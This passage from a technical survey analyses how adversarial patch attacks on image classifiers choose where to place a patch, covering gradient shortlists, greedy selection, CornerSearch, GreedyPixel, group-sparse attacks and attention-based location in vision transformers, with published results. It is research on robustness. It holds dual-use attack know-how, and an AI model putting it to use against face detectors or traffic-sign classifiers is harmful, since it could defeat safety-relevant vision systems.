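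At a correlation of 0 the scores carry no information, so that row gives the result of testing blocks at random. Testing 30 random blocks yields 2.0, which is better than taking the top-scoring block untested at a correlation of 0.5. The untested top block does better than 30 random tests only if the correlation exceeds 0.63. The gradient is still useful for choosing which blocks to test, because it raises the result of 30 tests from 2.0 to 2.9.

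*Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics* (Joshi and Nagaraja, 1995) shows how to use such results to choose a shortlist long enough for its best member to come close to the best overall. This is much easier than finding the very best. At a correlation of 0.5, a shortlist of 30 includes the best of the 1,000 blocks only about 39% of the time, yet its winner averages 2.9, against 3.2 for the best block overall. The same block is even less likely to come top on both measures. In simulations for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with 193 candidates, the chance of this reached 50% only at a correlation of about 0.92. The difference in loss is therefore a better measure than how often the shortlist and exhaustive search choose the same block, which would make the shortlist look much worse than it is.

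In the same model, the guarantee can fail for the loss after PGD. Suppose the gradient score has a correlation of 0.5 with both the final loss and the loss under grey, but the grey test adds no information about the final loss beyond the score. Taking the top score then gives an expected final effect of 1.6, while re-ranking 30 candidates with grey gives about 1.2, because the tests only move the attacker from the highest score to a lower one. Re-ranking does better once the correlation between the grey result and the final loss exceeds about 0.43, but nobody seems to have published that correlation for real models.

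### Overlapping candidates

Real blocks aren't independent. A 70-pixel square moved by 5 pixels shares 93% of its area with the original, so testing 30 clustered blocks may be equivalent to testing only a few independent ones. If it were equivalent to testing the top three independent blocks, the expected effect in the model would drop from 2.9 to 2.2.

Overlap also reduces the number of independent choices in the whole image. The face grid has 961 positions for a 70 × 70 square, but only nine such squares fit on the face without overlapping. The number of effectively independent positions is between these two. If there are 40 and the shortlist covers five of them, the expected effects at a correlation of 0.5 are 1.1 for the top score, 1.8 for the shortlist and 2.2 for exhaustive search. The order is the same as in the model with 1,000 candidates, but the potential gains are smaller.

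Spacing the candidates out, for example by non-maximum suppression, brings in lower-scoring blocks, but this reduces the result only slightly. In the model, even 30 independent blocks drawn at random from the top 100 would reach 2.7, compared with 2.2 for a shortlist that amounts to only three independent ones.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) gives a practical reason to space out the positions tested. Its attack moves a patch to nearby positions while optimising it, skipping several pixels at a time because shifts of a few pixels make no obvious difference. The noise of Karmon and colleagues was far more sensitive to shifts, but it was a finished pattern made for one exact position. A grey square has no pattern to misalign, so its effect should change smoothly as it moves.

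The same attack has a shortcut that could help an attacker refine the position after a spaced search. It tests positions along the row and the column separately, then combines the best of each. For a search of up to two pixels in every direction, this takes 8 tests instead of 24. But the combined position may be untested, so the guarantee no longer covers it. Testing it with one more forward pass restores the guarantee, provided the attacker keeps the old position if the new one is worse.

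When blocks are large, gradient scores add little to testing evenly spaced positions. Twenty-five squares of 70 × 70 pixels, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 face, cover the whole image, and every possible position shares more than half its area with one of them. An attacker could test all 25 without computing a gradient score and still have five of Wu and colleagues' 30 tests left for refinement. For a 20 × 20 block, the same density takes about 400 squares, so a way to choose which 30 to test is much more useful.

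### When good blocks never reach the shortlist

Re-ranking can't find a good block that the gradient score has excluded from the shortlist. If the scores are merely uninformative, as they may be on a model with masked gradients, a well-spaced shortlist is no worse than a random sample. If good blocks tend to get low scores, the shortlist is worse than a random sample. At a correlation of −0.3 between score and effect, the best of the top 30 blocks has an expected effect of 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the best of 30 random blocks. Clustering on the shortlist makes the result even worse, since the attacker may use all 30 tests on one unpromising region.

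Ranking by gradient can also fail simply because scores tie. If the gradient rounds to zero everywhere, a program that keeps the first positions it checks would return 30 neighbouring positions at one edge of the image.

The attacker can guard against all of these failures by reserving part of the shortlist for random positions. The guarantee still holds as long as the top-scored block stays on the list. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, replacing the ten lowest-scored of 30 candidates with random ones reduces the expected effect by less than 0.1. If a tenth of all positions are good and none of them is among the 20 highest-scored, ten random tests have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. If only one position in a hundred is good, the chance falls to about 10%.

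Kimhi and colleagues had success with random placement, which suggests that good positions are often common enough for testing a shortlist to work, at least with large patches. But their average result combines easy images with ones where almost no position works.

*Sparse-RS* (2020) chooses positions entirely at random. Its patch attack has no access to gradients, so it alternates between changing the fill and trying a new random location, and judges the changes by the measured loss. In untargeted attacks, it tries a new location after every four changes to the fill. It can make many poor guesses because it has 10,000 queries per image. An attacker with 30 tests needs gradients more.

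Mixing the two kinds of candidate also lets the attacker check the scores. With 20 gradient candidates and 10 random ones, a random candidate would win on about a third of images if the scores were uninformative, and on roughly one image in 20 if their correlation were 0.5. By counting these wins over a few hundred images, an attacker can tell whether the gradient is helping on a particular model, without any extra passes.

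### Direct evidence on shortlist length

Wu and colleagues compare their gradient shortlist only with exhaustive search, and none of their tables includes C = 1. Most of the comparisons measure the accuracy of models trained against each attack, which is a very indirect measure of the loss each attack reaches. The results are evidence that a shortlist can replace exhaustive search, but they don't show how much worse an attacker would do by taking the top score.

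Li and Ji found small gaps between the shortlist and exhaustive search, which fits the model's prediction that 30 tests come close to testing everything. But the gaps could also be small if the top score alone came close. Only a run with C = 1 could distinguish these two explanations.

The closest published test of how many candidates to try is in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that uses no gradients. The attack covers parts of an image with thin rectangles of flat colour, called strokes. To add a stroke, it tries several with random positions, angles and colours, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the original class. Once the strokes cover about 2% of the image, it starts replacing old strokes with better ones. Gupta and colleagues varied the number of candidates per stroke on 500 ImageNet photographs,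 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Candidates per stroke | Success on ResNet-50 | Average queries | Success on ViT-B/16 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.4% | 913 | 91.6% | 1,239 |
| 25 | 98.4% | 796 | 95.2% | 1,131 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 948 | 97.2% | 1,235 |

Testing more candidates raised the success rate on both models. On ResNet-50, going from 10 to 50 candidates cut the failures from about 23 images to one. The gain shrank as the number of candidates grew, which is consistent with the statistical model. The expected maximum of 10 standard normal values is 1.54, rising to 1.97 for 25 values and 2.25 for 50.

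Gupta and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of candidates, such as 25, gives the best balance because it has the lowest average number of queries. But this average counts every failed attack as 10,000 queries. Without the failures, the averages on ResNet-50 are about 475 queries for 10 candidates, 646 for 25 and 930 for 50. More candidates therefore always meant more queries among successful attacks, although this comparison slightly favors the smaller settings because it leaves out the hardest images, on which they failed. The best setting depends on how heavily the attacker counts a failure.

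This experiment supports testing more candidates in general, but it can't establish what C should be for a gradient shortlist. Its candidates are all random, so each extra one is as promising as the first, whereas a gradient shortlist is ordered from most to least promising. The attack also places many strokes and can replace poor ones later, which a single-block attacker can't do. It would keep testing replacements even with one candidate per stroke, so it has no real equivalent of C = 1.

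*InfraPatch* comes closer in another way, since it is a white-box attack with a single patch. In its control experiments, trying up to five random positions did better than using one. It ranks positions by the objective it then optimises, which avoids the mismatch between a grey probe and the final fill. But it also draws its candidates at random, and it doesn't report results for two, three or four positions.

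No published experiment appears to vary the shortlist length C for a gradient shortlist and report the resulting loss. An experimenter could easily run one by scoring every position on a face by gradient, then measuring the loss under grey at each position. Because each shortlist contains all the shorter ones, this single sweep gives the best grey loss for every C. Running PGD at the winning positions for six values of C, such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and the full grid, would show how much of the gain remains after optimisation. At the speeds Li and Ji measured, 1,000 faces would take about half an hour.

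A sample of that size should be enough. If two shortlist lengths gave different outcomes on 6% of images, with the longer one better on 4% and the shorter on 2%, the two-point gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The experiment should also include the top-scored block with extra PGD steps, to match the computation used for testing, and shortlists of random positions. If random shortlists did as well as gradient ones of the same length, the gain would come entirely from testing.

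An experimenter could answer part of the question with even less work by using the location maps of Kimhi and colleagues, which already contain the measured results. Adding the gradient scores, here the signed sums for each finished patch, would take only one forward and one backward pass per image. This comparison would show how quickly the best result on the shortlist approaches the best on the grid as C grows, but only for fills that stay the same.

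## Choosing several blocks at once

Some attackers can change more than one block, for example by putting several stickers on the same sign. The obvious method is to score all the blocks once and take the k highest. This can fail because blocks interact, much as pixels do inside a single block. Suppose an attacker who may cover two blocks measures these losses:

| Blocks covered | Actual loss change | Sum of the separate changes |
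|---|---|---|
| D | 3.0 | |
| E | 2.5 | |
| F | 1.0 | |
| D and E | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| D and F | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| E and F | 5.0 | 3.5 |

D and E are the two best single blocks, but covering either one hides much of the same evidence, so covering E after D adds only 0.2. Covering E and F together has more effect than covering them separately, and they form the best pair even though D is the best single block.

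A single gradient can't capture any of this. The first-order estimate is a sum over pixels, so for two blocks that don't overlap it is exactly the sum of the two separate estimates. To second order, the interaction between D and E is

Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, summed over i in D and j in E.

Once D is in place, the derivative at a value j in E changes from gⱼ to about gⱼ + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢ, summed over i in D. Multiplying this by δⱼ and summing over E gives E's old estimate plus the interaction. One new gradient computed with D in place therefore includes D's interaction with every other block. It also reflects the ReLUs that D has switched on or off.

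The attacker could test every set of blocks instead of relying on estimates, but the 875 positions on the face grid form 382,375 pairs and about 111 million triples.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection adds one block at a time and never reconsiders it. Applied to the shortlist procedure, it has four steps.

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current image, with the blocks chosen so far in place, and score every block that doesn't overlap them.
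2. Paste the probe into each of the C highest-scoring blocks in turn and measure the loss.
3. Keep the block with the highest loss and return to step 1 until there are k blocks.
4. Run PGD on all the fills together.

Choosing the blocks takes k(C + 1) forward passes and k backward passes. For three blocks and 30 candidates, that is 93 forward and 3 backward passes. The final optimisation takes no more passes than it would for one block, because each backward pass gives the gradient for all the fills.

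If the chosen blocks stay grey until step 4, the attacker selects the second block using an image that differs from the final one. Running 30 PGD steps after each round corrects this and raises the total to 183 forward and 93 backward passes, including the final optimisation. These steps should help most when the first fill adds evidence for an unlikely class, as in the toaster example, because blocks that support that class then rise in the ranking.

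In the table, greedy selection takes D first and then F, for a loss change of 3.6. This beats the 3.2 from the two best single blocks but is well short of the best pair's 5.0. The attacker can improve the selection with a round of replacements, removing each chosen block in turn and testing alternatives with the others still in place. Here, replacing D with E gives the best pair, E and F. A full round takes about as many passes as the original selection.

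### Lazy re-evaluation and diminishing returns

Much of the testing in later rounds may be unnecessary. If a candidate added little in the first round and can only add less in the second, the attacker needn't test it again. This reasoning assumes diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that adding a block to a set gains at least as much as adding the same block to a larger set that contains the first set.

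*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) uses the assumption to save tests in an attack without gradients. Every value in the image moves by either +ε or −ε, and the attack chooses which values go up. It keeps the candidates in order of their last measured gain and retests only the top one. If that candidate's new gain is still higher than the next candidate's old gain, the attack accepts it without testing the rest. Otherwise, the attack puts it back in the list with its new gain and retests whichever candidate is now at the top.

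The shortcut fails when a block's gain rises. Suppose that in the example above, a fourth block, G, added 0.4 in the first round but would add 2.0 once D is in place. The attacker retests E, which now adds 0.2, and then F, which adds 0.6. Since 0.6 is more than G's old 0.4, the attacker accepts F without retesting G, which is now the better choice.

Moon and colleagues use a two-pixel example to show that diminishing returns don't hold in general. In a two-class linear model, raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if the first is low and 1.43 if it is high. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᵘ), where u is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. This curve gets steeper as u rises, so any two changes that each raise u by a fixed amount add more to the loss together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the model starts out 99% certain of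 the true class and each of two blocks raises u by 4.6, the first adds about 0.7 to the loss and the second about 3.9.

An attacker can remove this effect by measuring gains in u instead of the loss. With two classes, this doesn't change which block is chosen within a round, since a higher u always means a higher loss. But it can affect lazy re-evaluation, which compares gains from different rounds. Interactions within the network remain, and they can raise or lower a block's gain.

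It is less clear how much these interactions matter in practice. On 100 images and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Moon and colleagues found that greedy selection usually reached about the same loss as PGD. A local search that could also remove earlier choices did slightly better. This is encouraging, but adversarially trained networks are nearly linear, so interactions should be weakest in them. The changes were also limited to 8/255. And a good final loss doesn't show that returns diminished as blocks were added.

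Their theoretical guarantee for local search allows for violations by subtracting the worst violation between any two elements, multiplied by a number that grows with the square of the number of elements. On ImageNet photographs, the attack starts with an 8 × 8 grid in each of three colour channels, or 192 elements. If the chosen set and the best set each contain half of them, the multiplier is about 9,000, so even a violation of 0.01 would make the guarantee useless.

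The attack starts with large blocks and splits each into four after every round, so early decisions affect large areas of the image. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with changes limited to 0.05 per value, it succeeded on 98.5% of images with an average of 722 queries, compared with 99.9% for PGD, which used gradients. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) drop the fixed grid. They try squares at random positions, with random colour changes, and keep a square only if it improves the measured loss with all the earlier ones in place. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so a poor early choice isn't permanent.

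A white-box attacker could combine lazy re-evaluation with a fresh gradient, using the gradient to decide which old measurements to redo. If a block's gradient score has risen sharply since the last round, its gain may have risen too, so it is worth measuring again even if it was low on the list.

### CornerSearch: testing combinations

Greedy selection tests only sets that extend its earlier choices. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) rejects repeated greedy selection because it takes too much computation and works poorly when the first choices are poor. The paper's attack, CornerSearch, measures the effect of each single change once and then tests random combinations of the best ones. It changes individual pixels instead of blocks and uses no gradients.

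The attack first changes one pixel at a time to each of eight extreme colours, the corners of the RGB cube, and runs the model on every result. This takes 8,192 tests for a 32 × 32 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image. For each wrong class, the attack sorts the changes by how much they raise that class's logit relative to the original class's. It also makes a list of changes that favour any wrong class.

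It then draws k changes from the top N of a list, applies them all and runs the model again. The change in position i is drawn with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, the first change has a 1.99% probability on each draw and the last has 0.01%. Three-quarters of the draws come from the top half. In the main experiments on small images, Croce and Hein made 1,000 combinations per list for each k. They increased k from two pixels to at most 50, stopping at the first success. The combinations don't depend on each other's results, so the model can process them in large batches.

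On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of images and changed a median of two pixels. SparseFool, which uses gradients, succeeded on all of them but changed a median of 12 pixels. The test on larger photographs used only 89 images. CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of these and changed a median of 50 pixels, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them and changed a median of 101. CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool on these photographs.

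Croce and Hein also built PGD₀, a method that needs less computation and relies on gradients throughout. It takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the changes to the k pixels where they matter most, restores the other pixels, and repeats. When 100 pixels could be changed in the larger photographs, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% of images and CornerSearch on 64.0%. But on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, PGD₀ did better whenever it could change four or more pixels. Testing candidate changes is therefore not always worth the extra computation, even when the changes are as large as the image format allows.

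The method is easier to apply to blocks than to pixels because there are far fewer candidates. A shortlist of 30 blocks contains 435 pairs, so an attacker can test every non-overlapping pair with half the forward passes of an exhaustive search for one block. The same shortlist contains 4,060 triples, and at that number biased sampling starts to become useful. In the example with D, E and F, testing all three pairs finds the best one.

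Combinations can include only blocks on the list, though. With the face detector that needs just one visible eye, neither eye would rank highly by gradient or by a single test, and greedy selection would not favor either one as its first choice. An attacker who suspects this kind of redundancy can test pairs of evenly spaced blocks instead. The 25 squares that cover a face at 70 × 70 pixels form 300 pairs, still fewer than the 961 grid positions for a single square.

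### GreedyPixel: a gradient order with tests

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient to decide the order in which it tests pixels, and the model's output to decide every change. In white-box mode, it computes the gradient of the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, sums the absolute gradients over each pixel's three colour channels, and sorts the pixels from highest to lowest sum.

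The attack then visits the pixels in this order. Each channel can move up or down by ε, which gives 2³ = 8 sign patterns for a colour pixel. The attack runs the model on all eight, with its earlier changes in place, and keeps the best pattern if it narrows the gap. Otherwise, it leaves the pixel unchanged. It stops as soon as the model makes a mistake. The gradient already suggests one of the eight patterns, so the attack tests the other seven in case the gradient has a sign wrong.

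With ε = 4/255 and no limit on the number of tests, the white-box attack succeeded on every image for all four standard models that Wang and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.3 seconds per image, slightly less than AutoAttack. On ImageNet, it was much slower than AutoAttack, taking 23.2 seconds per image against 2.6 on a ResNet-50, and 63.4 against 2.6 on a vision transformer.

Their comparison of pixel orders directly supports combining gradients with tests. They attacked the ResNet-50 with at most 20,000 tests per image, enough to cover 2,500 pixels, or about 5% of the image.

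| Source of the pixel order | Success rate | Average tests |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model's own gradient | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| The gradient of another model, ConvNeXt | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Random order | 54.9% | 14,149 |

The tests are the same in all three rows, so the difference between the first and the last comes from the gradient order. Another model's gradient is only a little better than no gradient. On CIFAR-10, where the limit allows more than two visits to every pixel, all the orders reached 100%, and the attacked model's gradient cut the average number of tests from 2,220 to 1,510. As with single blocks, the gradient helps most when the limit on tests is low.

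Wang and colleagues also tried recomputing the pixel order during the attack and restarting from the top of the list. Success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 97.4% when they did this every 100 steps, although it should have helped if interactions change which pixels matter. The attack probably kept returning to pixels it had already changed and so reached fewer new ones. The published pseudocode also computes the new order from the original image, which would give the same order every time. The result is therefore weak evidence against recomputing the gradient when selecting blocks, where the attacker excludes blocks already in use.

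Changing a single pixel can still help after one full pass, although Wang and colleagues argue that it can't. Pixels interact, so a change late in the pass can make an early pixel worth changing again. The attacker can be sure that no single-pixel change will help only after a complete pass in which nothing changes. Even then, changing two pixels together might help.

### Learning the blocks and the fill together

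Group-sparse optimisation starts with a change that may cover the whole image, instead of choosing the blocks first. It adds a penalty for every group of pixels the change uses, so that most groups end up unchanged. It relies on gradients throughout, but computes a new one at every step, so the choice of groups can adapt as the fill develops.

StrAttack, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, minimises

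f(x + δ) + γ Σ δᵢ² + τ Σ ‖δ_G‖,

where f is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its target class, and ‖δ_G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes in group G. The last sum runs over all groups. A step of the optimisation shortens every group's change by the same amount, which depends on τ, and sets any group shorter than that to zero. Other steps follow the gradient of f and enforce the limits on pixel values. Once the attack has settled on a set of groups, Xu and colleagues can fix it and optimise the fill again without the penalty.

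In targeted attacks with randomly chosen classes, StrAttack always succeeded. It changed an average of 487 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2,956 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that spreads small changes widely. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest Carlini–Wagner changes, so that both attacks changed the same number of values, 6.7% of its examples still worked. The largest changes in a good dense attack are evidently a poor guide to the best sparse one. An attacker who optimises the whole image and keeps the few blocks that changed most should therefore optimise again after choosing them.

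The penalty in StrAttack grows with the size of the change, so it discourages strong fills as well as extra groups. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, instead charge a fixed price λ for every group with any change at all. Each step moves δ against the gradient of the attack loss by 1/L, where L sets the step size, and then keeps or zeroes each group as a whole. If the changes stay within the permitted range, it keeps a group when the sum of its squared changes exceeds 2λ/L. At the first step, starting from the original image, this means keeping the groups for which

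Σ gᵢ² > 2λL.

This uses the squared-gradient score of Wu and colleagues, with a threshold instead of a shortlist. Later steps apply the rule to the accumulated change plus a new gradient step. The attack starts with a penalty so high that almost nothing changes, then lowers it in stages until the model outputs the target class.

With a limit of 0.05 per value, the attack always succeeded in targeted tests and used an average of 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also compared a version that penalises single values with earlier attacks. These are the ImageNet results, with the changed values averaged over nine target classes:

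| Attack | Changed values | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 10,837 | 71 |
| Homotopy attack | 2,706 | 517 |
| StrAttack | 55,410 | 2,243 |

GreedyFool adds pixels with large gradients and then removes the unnecessary ones. It is seven times faster than the homotopy attack but changes four times as many values. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra changes to greedy choices that get stuck. The comparison doesn't show whether greedy selection with block tests would also get stuck, because both attacks make small changes to single values.

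The newest of the three attacks is ATOS, from Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. It replaces the count of changed groups with a smooth approximation,

Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖² / 2σ²)), summed over all groups.

A group whose change has length 0.5 adds about 0.12 to this sum when σ is 1, and almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.1. The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty easy to optimise, and halves σ at each stage, so the sum gets closer to a true count of the changed groups. On ImageNet the groups are 16 × 16 windows placed every two pixels. Because the windows overlap, the changes don't have to line up with a coarse grid, and the attack tends to change neighbouring pixels.

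One run of ATOS has ten stages of 200 gradient steps, or 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. Greedily choosing and filling three blocks takes only 183 forward and 93 backward passes, but ATOS also searches for how few pixels are enough. On a ResNet-152, the untargeted version of ATOS always succeeded and changed an average of 666 of 50,176 pixels. GSE, another recent group-sparse attack, changed an average of 558 but failed on 1.6% of images. On a vision transformer, both always succeeded, and GSE changed an average of 374 pixels, compared with 860 for ATOS.

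Heshmati and colleagues put more weight on how concentrated the changes are, which they measure by counting the 8 × 8 windows that contain a changed pixel. ATOS has the lowest counts, but some look doubtful. On the transformer, it averages 860 windows for 860 changed pixels, although a compact patch of that size away from the edges would touch about 1,300.

Success rates also vary between papers. Zhu and colleagues report 100% for their homotopy attack on CIFAR-10. Heshmati and colleagues got 63% for the attack's untargeted group version on a different network, where it took about 1,500 times as long as ATOS. Heshmati and colleagues used a tighter limit on the size of the change, which may explain part of the gap in success rates. The attacks also have many settings, and it is hard to tune a competing attack as well as one's own.

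All three attacks use gradients to determine which groups to keep, and none compares candidate sets by running the model on each. The homotopy attack uses measured losses to choose its step size, and all three check whether the final image works, but masked gradients can still cause them to keep the wrong groups at every stage. The attacker also can't specify exactly three blocks, because the number of groups depends on the penalty. An attacker with a fixed number of blocks could instead add the surviving groups to the shortlist for greedy selection, where a forward pass can test each one.

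## Other ways to find a vulnerable location

A gradient shortlist ranks every block on the unchanged image, before the attacker has chosen a fill. Some attacks instead move the block while developing the fill. Others replace the input gradient with a map from a deeper layer of the model or from a different model, and some use no gradients.

### Moving the block while the fill develops

Rao and colleagues start with a block at a random position with a random fill, then alternate between changing the fill and moving the block. Each round begins with one signed gradient step on the fill, as in PGD. The attack then tries shifting the block two pixels up, down, left and right, runs the model on each of the four images, and keeps the shift that gives the highest loss. If no shift raises the loss, the block stays where it is. The attack returns the position and fill that reached the highest loss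 in any round.

The trial shifts take four extra forward passes, so each round needs five forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each. If a backward pass takes as much computation as one or two forward passes, the whole attack takes about 2.3 to 3 times as much computation as optimising a fill in one place. A lighter version tries one random direction per round, which takes only one extra forward pass.

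These trials use the fill that the attacker is optimising, which avoids the mismatch between a grey probe and a finished attack. But the fill adapts to its current position, so a nearly finished fill may do worse at every neighbouring position, even where a new fill optimised there would do better. The block will probably make most of its useful moves early, while the fill is still rough.

The attack can also stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at neighbouring positions but lower than at some position further away. A block can cross a face from one eye to the other only if the loss rises at nearly every two-pixel step, which may not happen on the skin in between. Rao and colleagues ran the attack from 1,000 random starts per image, with ten rounds each, and mapped where the blocks ended up. Many of the positions where blocks collected did not cause an error. But a block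 can move at most 20 pixels in ten rounds, so some of these runs may have been too short.

The published pseudocode has two flaws that an attacker can easily fix. First, it compares each trial with the loss from before the fill changed. If the new fill raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3 at the current position, but only to 2.1 after a shift to the right, the block moves right although staying would be better. Also testing the new fill at the current position would fix this. Second, each round repeats the forward pass of the previous round's winning trial. Reusing that pass would save one, so the extra test needn't add a pass overall.

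The other flaw involves a 10 × 10 square in the centre of the image, which Rao and colleagues keep clear so that the patch doesn't hide the object. The pseudocode picks the best of the four directions and cancels the move if it would enter the square, even when another direction would also raise the loss. A block can therefore get stuck at the square's edge.

Restarting from several random positions is the usual way to avoid getting stuck at a local best, and it is also a way to search for a location. Rao and colleagues attacked an ordinary traffic-sign classifier from 33 starts per image. The error rate was 12.5% when the block was always near the top left corner. Trying a new random position at each start accounted for most of the gain, raising the error rate to 95.4%, and adding trial shifts raised it to 98.8%.

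Shifts help more when there are few restarts. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches, three starts of 50 rounds gave an error rate of 16.8% without shifts and 25.7% with them. With 33 starts of at least 100 rounds, the rates were 60.9% and 63.3%. In the short test, trying one random direction per round did about as well (26.3%) as trying all four, so the other three passes may be unnecessary.

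On images this small, the attacker could try every position. An 8 × 8 block that avoids the central square has only 88 positions on a 32 × 32 image at a stride of two. The 33 starts use 6,000 fill updates in total, enough for 68 PGD steps at each position. Trial shifts make more sense on large images, but a block needs many rounds to cross a large image.

An attacker could instead let the block move directly to a distant part of the image. Each round's backward pass can give a gradient for the whole image, but the attack uses only the part inside the block. The attacker could use the rest of the gradient to score distant blocks, then test one or two of them with only one or two more forward passes.

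### Class activation and texture

The targeted attack in *IAP* is meant to be invisible to people, so it looks for a region that matters to the model and has enough texture to hide large changes. To find regions that matter, it uses Grad-CAM, a method that works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Each feature map Aᵏ records where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Its weight αₖ is the derivative of the true class's output with respect to the map, averaged over all positions. The class-activation map is then

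J = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ),

which is high where the network has found patterns that support the true class.

The attack multiplies J at each pixel by a measure of texture based on the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation among neighbouring pixels. Using the smaller value steers the patch away from straight edges, where people notice changes easily. A block's score is the sum of these products. The attack takes the highest-scoring block without running the model on any alternative.

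A class-activation map is smoother than an input gradient but much coarser. For a 224 × 224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions. That is enough for the 84 × 84 patches in *IAP*, but it barely distinguishes small blocks a few pixels apart. The map also shows where the evidence for the true class is, but a targeted attack has to add evidence for another class, and the map doesn't measure where that is easiest.

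The attack took about 19 seconds per image on Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer. *IAP* attributes most of the overhead to finding the location and suggests a larger stride to save time. A larger stride shouldn't be necessary, because an 84 × 84 block has 19,881 possible positions and a summed-area table gives all their scores almost at once.

The attack succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model. These rates are weak evidence that its way of choosing a location helps, because the patch covers 14% of the image and LaVAN succeeded on 93.6% to 100% without such a search. In its ablations, *IAP* varies the patch size, the number of updates, the penalty on visible changes and the update rule, one at a time, but it gives no success rates for another way of choosing the location. A fair comparison with random placement would need a smaller patch. With a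 patch covering 2% of the image, the attack succeeded only 72.2% of the time, so a difference between locations could show up in the success rate.

A version for attackers who can't read the model's weights uses a ResNet-50's class-activation map to choose where to attack other networks. Its untargeted attacks succeeded on 89% to 97% of images, but they weren't compared with random placement either, so it's unclear how much the map helped.

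### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers offer another internal map. DeiT, for example, works on 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. In every layer, it updates its description of each tile with a weighted average over all the tiles, and these weights are its attention. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, score tile j by the total attention it receives:

sⱼ = Σ aⱼ⁽ʰ,ⁱ⁾, summed over h and i,

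where aⱼ⁽ʰ,ⁱ⁾ is the weight of tile j in the update of tile i, and h counts the attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. They use the fifth layer by default and attack the tile with the highest score. Finding it takes one forward pass and no backward pass.

In their ablation, Fu and colleagues attacked one tile in each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs, choosing it at random, by its average absolute gradient, or by attention. The average absolute gradient ranks the tiles in the same order as the first-order score for free noise. The researchers optimised a full fill at the chosen tile, so the results show how choosing the tile with the top gradient score, without testing it first, compares with choosing one at random. The figures are the percentages of images the model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

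| Model | Random tile | Top gradient score | Top attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – |

On the ResNets, choosing the tile by gradient left 24% to 38% fewer images surviving than choosing it at random. On the transformers the gradient did not help, and on DeiT-S it did 4.3 points worse than a random tile. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause is unclear. If tiles with steep gradients tend to be poor targets on DeiT-S, a gradient shortlist would start with the wrong tiles, and an attacker would benefit from including some random ones.

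Choosing the location by attention worked better than choosing it at random on all three transformers, but only by 1.2 to 2.6 points. The choice of layer matters about as much. On DeiT-B, between 21.0% and 24.0% of images were still classified correctly, depending on which of the first six layers the attention came from.

The gradient's advantage on ResNets disappeared when Fu and colleagues attacked four tiles at once. On ResNet-50, 1.04% of images survived when the four highest-scoring tiles were attacked, and 0.60% survived when the tiles were random. The difference is only 11 images, but one would expect it if the top tiles sat close together and had overlapping effects.

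None of these rules includes testing the chosen location on the model. An attacker could cover each tile in turn with a grey square and measure the effect. This would take 196 forward passes, fewer than the 250 optimisation steps that Fu and colleagues use, but it may be a poor way to find vulnerable tiles in a transformer. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* reports that ordinary corruptions in 32 tiles, such as noise or blur, fooled DeiT-small on only 1.8% of images, while one optimised tile fooled it on 61.5%. Ordinary damage to a tile can have little effect on the transformer's output, so a short optimisation run at each candidate location would probably be more informative.

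The same paper maps the average success of an optimised tile at each position. Success was highest near the centre on ResNet-18 and similar everywhere on DeiT-tiny. ImageNet photographs usually have their object in the middle, so the experiments also included images with objects in the corners. Success on the ResNet was still highest near the centre. One suggested reason is that central pixels affect more of the network's units. On the transformers, success was similar at every position even for images with centred objects.

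Position may still matter within each image, because the average would also be flat if every photograph had a few weak tiles in different places. The map does rule out a fixed rule for transformers, such as aiming at the centre, which should help on a ResNet and needs no extra computation.

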